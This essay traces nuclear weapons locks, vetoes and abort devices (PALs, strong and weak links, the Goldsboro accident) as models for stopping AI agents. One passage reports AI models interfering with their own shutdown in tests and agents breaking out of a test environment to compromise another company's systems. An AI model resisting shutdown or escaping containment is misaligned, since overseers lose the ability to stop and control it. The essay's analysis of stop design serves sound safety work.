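# Abort and veto mechanisms that an autonomous agent cannot circumvent: the nuclear and missile record and AI shutdown

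## What locks, vetoes and aborts do

Abort and veto mechanisms let people stop a dangerous machine or keep it from starting. American engineers have built them for nuclear weapons and missiles since the early Cold War, from coded locks on warheads to explosive charges that break up stray rockets. People now need them for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and computers. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent may have reason to avoid being stopped.

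Nuclear engineers work to the rule that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it and must never detonate in any other circumstances. People in the field call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's nuclear handbook. The "never" applies even in cases of accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent, according to Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of *Always/Never*, its documentary on the subject.

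The two requirements conflict, because making a bomb more reliable can make it less safe. Early designers duplicated parts so that a bomb would still go off if one component failed, but every extra path for the firing signal is also an extra path for a stray current. The two requirements also carry different weight. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by a retired weapons safety engineer, recalls that the first designers aimed for fewer than one failure in fifty thousand uses, because the country had material for only a few bombs. In the early 1950s, with more material on the way, a review relaxed the goal to one in a hundred. The Department of Defense now allows at most one chance in a million of a premature nuclear detonation per credible accident, and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. These figures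 have different bases, so they can't be compared as ratios, and all of them are design requirements that no one can confirm by trial. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that the designers feared a premature detonation more than a dud.

A stop mechanism must also always stop the machine when the right person orders it to, and never otherwise. A missed stop is a needed stop that does not happen or comes too late. A wrong stop halts a sound system without need, either by error or because an enemy triggered it. Wrong stops are often less harmful than missed ones, but an enemy who could trigger the stops in a nuclear arsenal could disarm its owner.

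Adding a second stopping device reduces one kind of error but increases another, so somebody has to decide which kind is worse. Suppose a device misses one needed stop in a hundred and wrongly stops one sound operation in a thousand. If there are two independent devices and either can stop the machine, missed stops fall to one in ten thousand, while wrong stops roughly double to two in a thousand. If both devices must agree, wrong stops fall to one in a million, while missed stops rise to about two in a hundred. These figures assume that the devices fail independently, but a fire or a shared software fault can make both fail together.

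### The escalator button

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt machines, starts with one of the simplest stop mechanisms, the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can see the hazard, nobody needs permission to press the button, and pressing it usually makes riders safer.

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none reached for the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. According to *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), in the trade magazine Elevator World, about twelve people walked past him and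 the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall. The escalator kept running because no passer-by thought to press the button, although it was within reach and all of them were entitled to use it.

The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. On July 31 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that this time the person ahead pressed the button. The victim escaped with a hand injury. One rescue cannot show whether the campaign helped, especially since the second victim had someone right in front of them.

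Wrong stops happen on escalators too, and because an emergency stop is immediate, it can throw people off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first left its stop buttons unpublicized because officials feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Making a button easy to find reduces missed stops but increases wrong ones. London lets anyone press the button and fines those who do so without reasonable cause. Fines work tolerably where a wrong stop causes a few bruises and the police have some hope of finding the culprit, but they would be a poor way to protect a missile from wrong stops.

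### Before the order, after the order, after the start

Stop mechanisms differ in when they act, and a good deal follows from the timing.

A *lock* acts before authorization, keeping a machine from acting until someone supplies what the lock requires. The example here is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. It belongs to what the U.S. military calls use control, the measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. The word "delay" appears in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996). Part of a lock's purpose is to delay a thief long enough for the owner to get the weapon back.

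A *veto* is one party's power to keep an action from starting after others have authorized it. Crews of American land-based missiles hold such a power. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, a launch takes votes from two separate crews, so no crew can launch alone. A single launch control centre can also try to inhibit a launch that others have voted for, and several centres acting together can override it. The override exists because one disloyal or mistaken crew might otherwise block an order that the President had properly given.

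A party can veto a launch either by withholding its agreement or by sending a signal to stop it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes Minuteman sites where another launch centre or an airborne command post had to agree before a launch could proceed. When a launch needs another party's agreement, that party can block it by doing nothing, but an enemy can also block it by cutting the communication line. If the veto instead depends on an active signal, cutting the line removes the veto.

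An *abort* ends a process that has already begun. The standard case is flight termination, in which a safety officer or an onboard system destroys a rocket that endangers people on the ground. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* defines flight abort as a process to limit hazards to the public.

When a lock or a veto works, the weapon stays where it was. An abort stops something already in motion and leaves wreckage or half-finished work. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where simply cutting the power may cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Machinery standards therefore distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power. The designer of an abort has to specify the state the machine should end up in, and sometimes the order of the steps to reach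 it.

Locks and ordinary abort devices also differ in what happens when no signal arrives. If no signal reaches a lock, nothing happens, so the likely error is a wrong stop, in which the owner cannot use a sound weapon. If no signal reaches an ordinary abort device, the machine carries on, so the likely error is a missed stop. Designers can reverse the abort device's default. Process plants are commonly set up so that a loss of power or signal drives the plant toward its safe state. The drawback is that a broken wire shuts down the plant even when nothing else is wrong.

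### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian plants, uses the words in much the same way. It uses "safety" for running a plant without endangering the public or the environment, and "security" for guarding it against threats such as theft.

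This difference limits what a designer can promise. An engineer can estimate how hot burning jet fuel gets, test a component at that temperature, and state a probability of failure. A thief, unlike a fire or a lightning strike, looks for the weak spot and learns from failed attempts. Stevens defines use control, in concept, as the probability that an adversary who already holds a weapon could make it detonate, but adds that one cannot meaningfully express the risk that way because it depends entirely on who the adversary is. The one-in-a-million figures therefore apply only to safety, and anyone who quotes a similar figure for a lock under deliberate attack should explain where it came from.

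The two concerns also entered the weapons programme at different times. Until the mid-1950s, crews stored the fissile core apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it only in preparation for war. No accident could produce a nuclear explosion in peacetime, and Stevens calls this control absolute except against deliberate, unauthorized human action. Newer designs sealed the fissile material inside the explosive at the factory, which used scarce material better but made accidental nuclear detonation a matter of probability. Unauthorized use became a serious, separate worry in the late 1950s, when those responsible recognized the new risks of stationing American weapons in other NATO countries.

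Safety and security affect each other in actual devices. The 1996 manual calls use control and safety inseparable, and requires designers to check every use-control feature for its effect on safety. Some American weapons carry a system that senses tampering and destroys critical components without human intervention, so a false alarm would cause a wrong stop. Safety devices can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that targeted the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

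### Four sources of defeat

The designer of a stop mechanism has to consider whether an accident, an outsider, an insider or the controlled machine itself could defeat it.

Weapons engineers guard against accidents mainly with passive features, which work whether or not anyone intervenes. To stop outsiders, they combine guards and barriers to delay an intruder until a response force can arrive. Insiders are harder to stop because they may already hold the keys. The NRC's security glossary defines an ["active insider"] as a person with unescorted access who takes direct action to help an attack.

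The Department of Defense uses background checks and the two-person rule. The rule requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

Weapons engineers designed safeguards against accidents, outsiders and insiders. They did not treat the weapon itself as an adversary, because a missile that misses its destruct signal has only malfunctioned. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. Even in Volkswagen's diesel scandal, managers and engineers had rigged the cars to cheat on emissions tests. A capable AI agent, by contrast, can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act against that mechanism.

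In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised another company's systems. It is much less clear how often to expect such behaviour. Perez notes that the experiments use stylized dilemmas, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody has a base rate for ordinary use. In one benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at roughly 16 percent. Agents also make the opposite error. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger it mistook for its owner told it to. Researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the task of designing a capable agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor provokes the order.

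An agent has no single place where a stop button could go. Its core is a model, whose *weights* are the large set of numbers that training produced. Servers load a copy of the weights and compute the model's output, which is only text or a request until a conventional program carries it out. That program uses tools such as a web browser or a file system, and accounts for which it holds the passwords or digital keys. For example, a model asked to send an email produces a request, and the program that controls the mail account sends the email.

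This division gives people several places to intervene. They can withhold access to an account from the start, which is a lock. They can require a person's approval before a payment goes out, which gives that person a veto. They can revoke an agent's keys while it is working, which is an abort. Because the program is ordinary software, revoking the keys does not depend on the model's cooperation, so long as the agent cannot reach the controls. But a halt in one place may leave activity running in another, and it does not recall instructions already sent. The developer, the business that deploys the agent and the operator of the servers can each stop part of the system, but in Perez's assessment none of them can stop all of it.

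## Coded locks inside nuclear weapons

The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons after it had placed many of them within reach of its allies. Early in 1960, after new agreements and changes to the Atomic Energy Act, it deployed weapons more widely in Europe, both at American bases and at those of other NATO countries. In a war, allied crews would fly some of the aircraft and fire some of the missiles, but American custodians were to control the warheads until then.

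According to *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a newspaper report of November 1965, officials had given the impression in public testimony that the United States would keep the warheads locked up separately until an attack. Within months of the change in the law, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, found that the Defense Department had already mounted warheads on some allied weapons.

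Members of the committee toured the European sites in December 1960. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. On one runway they found an allied aircraft ready to take off at the first warning, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and fully operational nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

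Agnew was still telling this story as a conference speaker many years later, according to *Greetings from Los Alamos*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. The details are admittedly hazy in the account quoted there, which doesn't settle whether the pilot was German or Turkish. The committee's general finding, that the Defense Department had inadequate control over the weapons it had stationed in Europe, does not depend on the anecdote. Weapons designers later adopted an idea in Agnew's advice, which was to make the bomb unusable rather than kill the pilot, because another pilot could have taken his place.

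### From a safety switch to a presidential order

The device that became the permissive action link, or PAL, began as protection against accidents. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, already had switches that kept a warhead inert until it sensed the conditions of its flight. Those switches did not suit demolition munitions, which do not fly. According to Stevens, Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, and these pulses took the place of the flight conditions. Stevens adds that the pulses formed a code, though not in the cryptographic sense.

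Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had described this work to Agnew in a routine briefing in 1960. After the European trip, Agnew connected it with the committee's complaint. If a weapon would not arm without a particular signal, whoever held the signal controlled the weapon, even with someone else's pilot in the cockpit.

Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961 and early 1962, and some of their members thought that guards and fences were enough. Several of the papers survive in a National Security Archive collection, part of which appears in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks" to prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation. John Pender, who reviewed the proposal for the State Department, pointed out that an interlock could not keep anyone from seizing a weapon,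 but granted that it would probably remove the main motive for doing so. A task force under General Earle Partridge then recommended that the government give priority to developing "permissive links".

The original name had been "prescribed action link". The armed services, many of whose officers disliked the whole idea, insisted on "permissive".

On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether the weapons were for American or allied forces. He did so in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He attached a memorandum in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, frankly described what the locks could and could not do.

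Wiesner listed four possible objectives, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

- to protect a weapon against a single deranged person;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
- to make sure that a weapon was useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

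Wiesner thought that existing measures already gave at least partial protection against a deranged individual, and that the locks then available would make that protection much stronger and deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. The locks could not fully protect a seized weapon. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock, and he urged an aggressive research programme to develop one.

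A lock could also disable a weapon when the President wanted it to work. Wiesner did not expect the hardware to make weapons less reliable, but a weapon would stay inert if the code never arrived from headquarters. He treated this as a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. This reassured people who feared that the locks would hinder fighting a war. But it also meant that how much a lock restrained anyone depended on who held the code, and commanders could change who held it without touching the weapon.

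Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes for installing the locks. It covered American weapons committed to NATO, including those based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, and was estimated to finish in August 1964. The narrowest programme covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, expected to finish that one by June 1963.

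The commission received an extra $23 million for the work. Some weapons had PALs by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore instructed the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission. The following March, the National Security Council gave the programme top priority in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

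### What each generation added

A PAL code unlocks a weapon but does not order its use. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), distinguishes the enabling message, which unlocks the weapon, from the authorization message, which permits its use. The codes that travel with the President belong to the authorization message. They prove who is giving the order and do not unlock any weapon.

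The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits, which kept a crew from arming the weapon. Later models had four digits so that two people could each know half, which engineers call split knowledge. Each person has a veto, because either can keep the weapon locked by withholding their half. Mechanical locks were supposed to be a stopgap for weapons that engineers could not easily refit, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, but they lasted much longer. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had them.

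Category A was the first true PAL, an electromechanical switch built on Wilkes's invention. It went into missile warheads. A crew entered a four-digit code through a portable device, and had to do so on the ground before committing the missile to its target. The lock itself could now sit inside the weapon and respond to a signal, where a mechanical lock needed someone to turn a dial. A declassified government sheet, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), describes such switches as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear weapons. The wording is apt, since the switch did not replace the custodian, the guards or the chain of command. (The date is doubtful. The sheet refers to the Department of Energy, which Congress created only in 1977.)

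Category B was for bombs and added remote entry, which let the aircrew send the four-digit code from a controller in the cockpit. Crews could also relock the weapon, change its code, or check whether a code was right without arming anything. Relocking let a commander who had unlocked weapons as a precaution regain control if the crisis ended peacefully.

Later versions of Category B limited the number of tries. Four decimal digits allow only ten thousand combinations, so a thief who could keep guessing would eventually find the right one. According to the table of PAL types in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), these locks shut down after too many wrong entries and stayed shut until someone reset them. The limit created a new risk that a flustered crew or a saboteur could disable a working weapon.

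Category C limited the number of tries and used a single six-digit code, which raised the possible combinations to a million. Most published accounts leave it out, and it may have been just a late version of Category B.

Category D locks accepted several six-digit codes, any of which could unlock the weapon, and different weapons could share some codes and differ in others. Headquarters could therefore unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission and leave the rest locked. Before this, commanders had to either give many weapons the same code, so that releasing one released them all, or send a separate code for each. Category D also had training codes, which let crews practise without unlocking anything, and codes that disabled the weapon. Engineers designed it for the Lance, a short-range Army missile, and then used it in bombs and artillery shells.

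Category F works much like Category D but uses twelve-digit codes. Published lists contain no Category E. The Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes a requirement that crews enter two different codes at about the same time. Like the old four-digit locks, this splits the knowledge needed to arm a weapon, so nobody can arm one alone.

Even with better locks, the government had to decide where to keep the codes. Cotter described the dilemma in a 1987 chapter on peacetime nuclear operations. If too many people held the codes, the government could lose control of the weapons, but if the codes were kept in only a few places, an enemy could destroy those places and leave the weapons locked. The Defense Department gave high priority to surviving an attack, so the codes were distributed fairly widely, although not as far down as the commanders of individual weapons.

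### Picking a lock and going around it

A thief can defeat a lock either by picking it (finding the code or otherwise getting it to open) or by going around it, as a car thief does when he starts the engine without touching the ignition lock. Longer codes and limited tries help only against picking. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), report that PAL designers regarded going around the lock as the real challenge from the beginning.

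A PAL matters most after guards and fences have failed, when a thief may have the weapon in a private place and plenty of time to study it. No barrier can be expected to hold indefinitely under those conditions. So in 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California gave up on an indestructible lock and set out to make a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL or tried to bypass it.

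Sandia was less keen at first. In the autumn of 1961, the weapons laboratories were drafting a joint statement on nuclear safety, and Stevens was assigned to get Livermore to drop its section on an extreme version of the PAL. Livermore's Marvin Gustavson replied that he had already toned the text down as far as he would, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if Sandia did not accept it. Sandia gave way, and the final statement recommended investigating ways to make weapons more resistant to tampering. Two years later, the Atomic Energy Commission transferred the research to Sandia.

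The engineers who took it over were used to working to a specification, but Stevens recalls that nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them. Sandia therefore set up teams to play the adversary, a practice its staff called "blackhatting". It also hired two outside organizations, the Stanford Research Institute and a small local company, to attack the candidate designs between July 1963 and November 1965. Managers wanted attackers who were independent of the designers and had not picked up the habits of a career in nuclear weapons. Stevens came to suspect that deep knowledge of the technology might matter more than independence.

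Stein and Feaver write that by 1964 the laboratories had shown that the approach worked. The development projects were complete by late 1965, but there was no military customer, so Sandia shelved the technology and disbanded the design team. The technology reached the stockpile later, in weapons with Category D and F locks. If someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass one of these locks, the weapon becomes permanently inoperative and has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

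Stein and Feaver also give the strongest published claim for the locks' effectiveness. They report that experts believed even a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. Dan Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman quote a weapons designer who compared detonating a weapon without the code to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

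Officials have claimed less for PALs. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual claims only that they cause delay. Admiral Gerald Miller told a congressional hearing in 1976 that the devices existed to reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation. U.S. Air Force doctrine is blunter, describing PALs as systems that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon before entering an authorized code, but this summarizes their purpose and does not measure how well they resist attack.

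The cautious wording is the safer guide. Miller spoke before some of the later locks entered service, so his words may understate what those can do, but the Defense Department was still writing "delay" almost a decade after Stein and Feaver's book. Nobody outside the government can test Stein and Feaver's claim, and they do not say how the experts arrived at it. The adversary teams at Sandia attacked the hardware but did not test the handling of codes or other administrative procedures. Even if the locks withstood every attack, that would not show what happens when someone who legitimately holds a code misuses it or gives it away.

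The current policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), requires measures to "prevent" unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means". That standard covers the whole arrangement of guards, screening, procedures and devices, and is not a performance figure for the lock.

### Disabling a weapon on purpose

The Department of Defense lists two other features alongside the PAL. When someone activates *command disablement*, it disables critical parts of the warhead. An *active protection system* may detect an attempt to tamper with the warhead and start the disabling action itself.

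Command disablement is meant for custodians who can see that they are about to lose a weapon. They must recognize the danger in time and be willing to disable a valuable weapon of their own. If they hesitate, or if the attackers reach them first, the weapon is not disabled. Active protection still works after the custodians are dead or gone, but a false alarm can trigger it. The two features therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Neither necessarily destroys the weapon permanently. Stevens defines command disablement as making parts of the weapon inoperable for a period of time, against a specific threat.

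Before such features existed, soldiers would have had to blow the weapons up. By 1961 the Defense Department had drafted a manual for destroying nuclear weapons in place with explosive charges just before an enemy overran the site. Stevens later watched troops rehearse this at sites across Europe. Their speed impressed him, but on reflection he was astonished at how much collateral damage destroying so many weapons would have caused. The conventional explosive in a weapon can scatter plutonium when it goes off, and a Los Alamos study of 1960 had found that, for certain bomb designs, one exploding weapon could affect others stored nearby. Destroying the weapons to keep them from the enemy could thus have contaminated the territory they were there to defend. Disabling a few critical components from within can achieve the same military result with much less harm.

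### Where the locks were not used

A PAL protects a weapon for only part of its life. It should open as soon as practical after a valid authorization arrives, so that the force is ready to act. A safety device should let arming proceed as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. Both work by interrupting the arming process, but Sandia's engineers refused to combine them because a single device would have compromised at least one of the two functions. Sandia put the two kinds of work in separate departments.

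A weapon can be unlocked long before it is used. Crews of B-1 bombers on alert unlocked the PALs before take-off because the aircraft had been built without cockpit controls for them, apparently to save money. In flight, a separate coded system blocked release of the weapons until an authorization code came through. The Department of Defense describes two systems of this type in its 1996 manual. The Code Enable System serves strategic bombers and submarines, and the Positive Enable System requires a code before anyone can launch an intercontinental missile.

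The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report. Bombers and land-based missiles got coded controls only in the mid-1970s, after the government had begun to take the threat from insiders more seriously. The unlock code at the missile silos was reportedly a row of zeros.

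Most naval weapons never had PALs in normal service. The Navy argued that thieves could hardly reach a warhead on a ship at sea and that no foreign crews had custody of naval weapons, so the two worries that had led to the locks in Europe mostly did not apply. Crews activated a PAL only when a weapon came ashore, and then only on certain types such as nuclear depth charges. The argument did not cover all naval weapons, since Kennedy's 1962 order included those for carrier aircraft in European waters.

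The strongest reason not to use coded locks on submarines was that radio reaches a submerged boat slowly and unreliably. A lock that needed a code from shore would wrongly block a launch whenever the radio link failed. Missile submarines are meant to strike back after an enemy attack, when headquarters and transmitters might be gone. With such locks, an enemy could have disarmed the fleet by destroying the transmitters, without finding any of the boats. The Navy instead relied on a launch procedure that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew.

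That arrangement guarded well against a lone officer, but the crew acting together could still physically launch without an outside order. In the late 1990s the Navy added a coded control to its missile submarines as well.

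## Devices that prevent accidental detonation

Coded locks protect a nuclear weapon from people, but crashes and fires require other devices. The best-known test of those devices came shortly after midnight on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air, and it carried two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. The right wing failed, three of the eight crew died, and both bombs fell out of the aircraft.

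In wartime, the crew would have prepared a bomb for release by pulling out a safing pin with a cord that ran to the cockpit. At Goldsboro, the bomb bay twisted and pulled the pin out instead. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review by Sandia's R. N. Brodie that describes what then happened to the first bomb. As it fell clear, a generator supplied internal power. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb landed, a switch that closes on impact sent the firing signal. The bomb did not detonate, because the ready/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still on "safe".

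The second bomb's parachute never opened, and it hit the ground before its timer could start the high-voltage battery. When a disposal team dug the ready/safe switch out of the mud, its indicator pointed to "armed". According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia's post-mortem found that the impact had turned the indicator but also damaged the contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. Searchers never recovered one part that contained uranium, and the Air Force bought the right to control digging at the site.

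### How close it came

Official reviews agree that a single switch kept the first bomb from detonating, but they draw different conclusions from this. The 1961 post-mortem found that the switch had worked as intended and criticized the cords instead. In 1969 a Sandia supervisor, Parker Jones, wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones also faulted the switch, pointing to several weapons that had flown with one enabled because of shorted wires or human error, as the Sandia engineer Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Hancock (2021), in *Brush with Catastrophe*, a post for the U.S. National Archives, also considers it remarkable luck that the lone switch prevented a detonation.

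The reviews also contradict each other on whether the second bomb's conventional explosive detonated. Brodie wrote that it detonated on impact, while the Defense Department's summary states that no explosion occurred. The summary is almost certainly right, since the recovery team found the explosive undetonated. Even the National Security Archive at first named the wrong bomb as the near miss, and corrected the error two days later.

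Nobody can say how likely the first bomb was to detonate. In an internal film that Wellerstein quotes, a Sandia engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which ready/safe switches operated inadvertently, but we can't calculate a probability from that count without knowing how many switches were in service. Jones's worry still seems better founded than the verdict of 1961, because a 28-volt signal from the aircraft would move the switch, and a mid-air breakup could bring the wrong wires into contact.

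Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb and found that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate first. Four controls offer much less protection if one event can operate most of them. The pressure switches, for example, responded to an accidental fall just as they would to a deliberate drop.

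According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to the crash, and the kit was waiting for the Air Force to install it. After Goldsboro, the Air Force withdrew this type of bomb from deployment until it had installed the modification. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such safety changes reached the weapons on time, either then or perhaps even when he wrote in 2001.

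### The official targets

The first attempts to set safety limits for nuclear weapons were rough. Weaver describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs, but one in 125 years for the smaller atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were using figures that nobody could compare, because some stated a risk per year, others stated a risk per lifetime, and some lowered the stated risk by factoring in how rarely accidents happened.

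In 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the limits on the probability of accidental detonation that are essentially still in force. The probability may not exceed one in a billion per warhead lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. Both limits apply until the weapon receives its prearming signal, after which detonation is presumably intended. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes 1990), a panel report for the House Armed Services Committee, reproduces his criteria.

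The one-in-a-million target applies to the chance that a weapon produces a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened, so an air force cannot meet it by showing that its bombers rarely crash. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. If each accident had exposed one weapon that just met the target, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation in the 32 accidents would have been about one in 31,000.

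Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear detonation are weak evidence that the weapons were safe, because at 95 percent confidence the risk could still have been as high as nine percent per accident. The evidence is even weaker because many of the early accidents involved bombs whose fissile cores were stored separately.

### Barriers, strong links and weak links

Sandia set up a safety department around the time of Walske's criteria. Its engineers soon concluded that they could not calculate whether existing weapons met the criteria, so they began exposing components to fire and other abuse. In the tests, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact. Designers had assumed that heat would open soldered joints and that a short circuit to ground would leave a dud. The department displayed the wreckage from the tests in a "burned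 board room" for Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials.

The engineers responded with an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which Sandia developed by 1972. They wanted a weapon that would stay safe even in an accident nobody had foreseen, and they built its protection in steps.

Weapon designers first enclosed the parts essential to detonation in an *exclusion region*, behind barriers that keep out electrical energy. Because no barrier is perfect, the parts inside also need a kind of energy that common electrical sources in an accident do not supply, so a little leakage does no harm.

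The weapon would be useless if the region were completely closed, so arming power needs a way in. It can enter only through *strong links*, switches that cover small openings in the barrier and block power unless they receive a specific input. The design calls for two strong links, one that takes its input from the operator and one that takes it from conditions that match the weapon's proper flight. If an accident breaks a strong link, the link should fail in the blocking position.

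The operator's input is a complex pattern called the *unique signal*. Stray electricity is very unlikely to produce the right pattern, whereas a crossed wire could supply the steady voltage that operated the old ready/safe switch. A fault inside the weapon cannot release a stored copy of the pattern either, because the weapon holds none until the crew deliberately arms it. A wrong pattern makes the strong link lock permanently in the safe position. This gives more protection in an accident, but a genuine signal that arrives garbled could also lock the link.

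The flight input comes from sensors that respond to conditions such as acceleration or air pressure. A warhead in a burning storage building has not been launched, so this second link should stay open. In the late 1950s, the Army resisted adding such sensors to missile warheads because it thought another switch would make the weapons less reliable. The sensors are least useful in an accident like Goldsboro, where the bomb fell from an aircraft, as it would in an intentional drop. Donnell gives this as the reason for adding the unique signal, which shows that a person meant to use the weapon.

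A long fire could still open the barrier or the strong links while the rest of the weapon worked, because burning aircraft fuel reaches about 1,000°C and even exotic alloys can weaken in such heat. The designers therefore make at least one essential part, the *weak link*, fail first. It might be a capacitor that stores the electrical charge needed for detonation and contains a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong links and barriers would fail. Other weak links fail in a crushing impact.

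The order in which parts fail matters more than how long any one part survives. Donnell defines assured safety as keeping dangerous energy away from the essential parts until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. Once the weak link has failed, the strong links can be allowed to fail too, because the weapon no longer works.

Designers give up the "always" half of the always/never rule for accidents. Donnell defines an abnormal environment as one in which the weapon must remain safe but need not remain fully reliable. A bomb that has been through a fuel fire is of little use to its owner anyway, so almost nothing is lost if a safety device wrongly prevents it from detonating.

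These devices block the electrical path to a nuclear detonation, but they do not keep the conventional explosive from going off in a crash. Walske set a separate rule that if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Conventional explosions scattered plutonium, with no nuclear yield, when a B-52 crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966. A less sensitive explosive is much less likely to detonate in a crash, but it contains only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight. In 1983 officials chose the more sensitive kind for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile, mainly to preserve the missile's range with a full load of eight warheads.

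### Why two good switches may not be enough

Testing and analysis gave Drell and colleagues confidence that one strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. The target is one in a million, which is why the design needs two. If the links fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of the two probabilities:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A third independent barrier of the same quality would reduce the probability to one in a billion. Engineers could never run enough trials to demonstrate that figure directly, but they can hope to show that each switch fails at most once in a thousand times and then multiply the probabilities.

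However, this calculation holds only if the links fail independently. Suppose that one accident in 100,000 defeats both links, perhaps through heat that neither can withstand. That adds ten failures per million accidents to the one already allowed, for a total of about eleven. The weapon's failure rate is now about eleven times its target, although each link is still about as good as before. Adding a third link would not prevent the ten extra failures if the same accident defeated it too.

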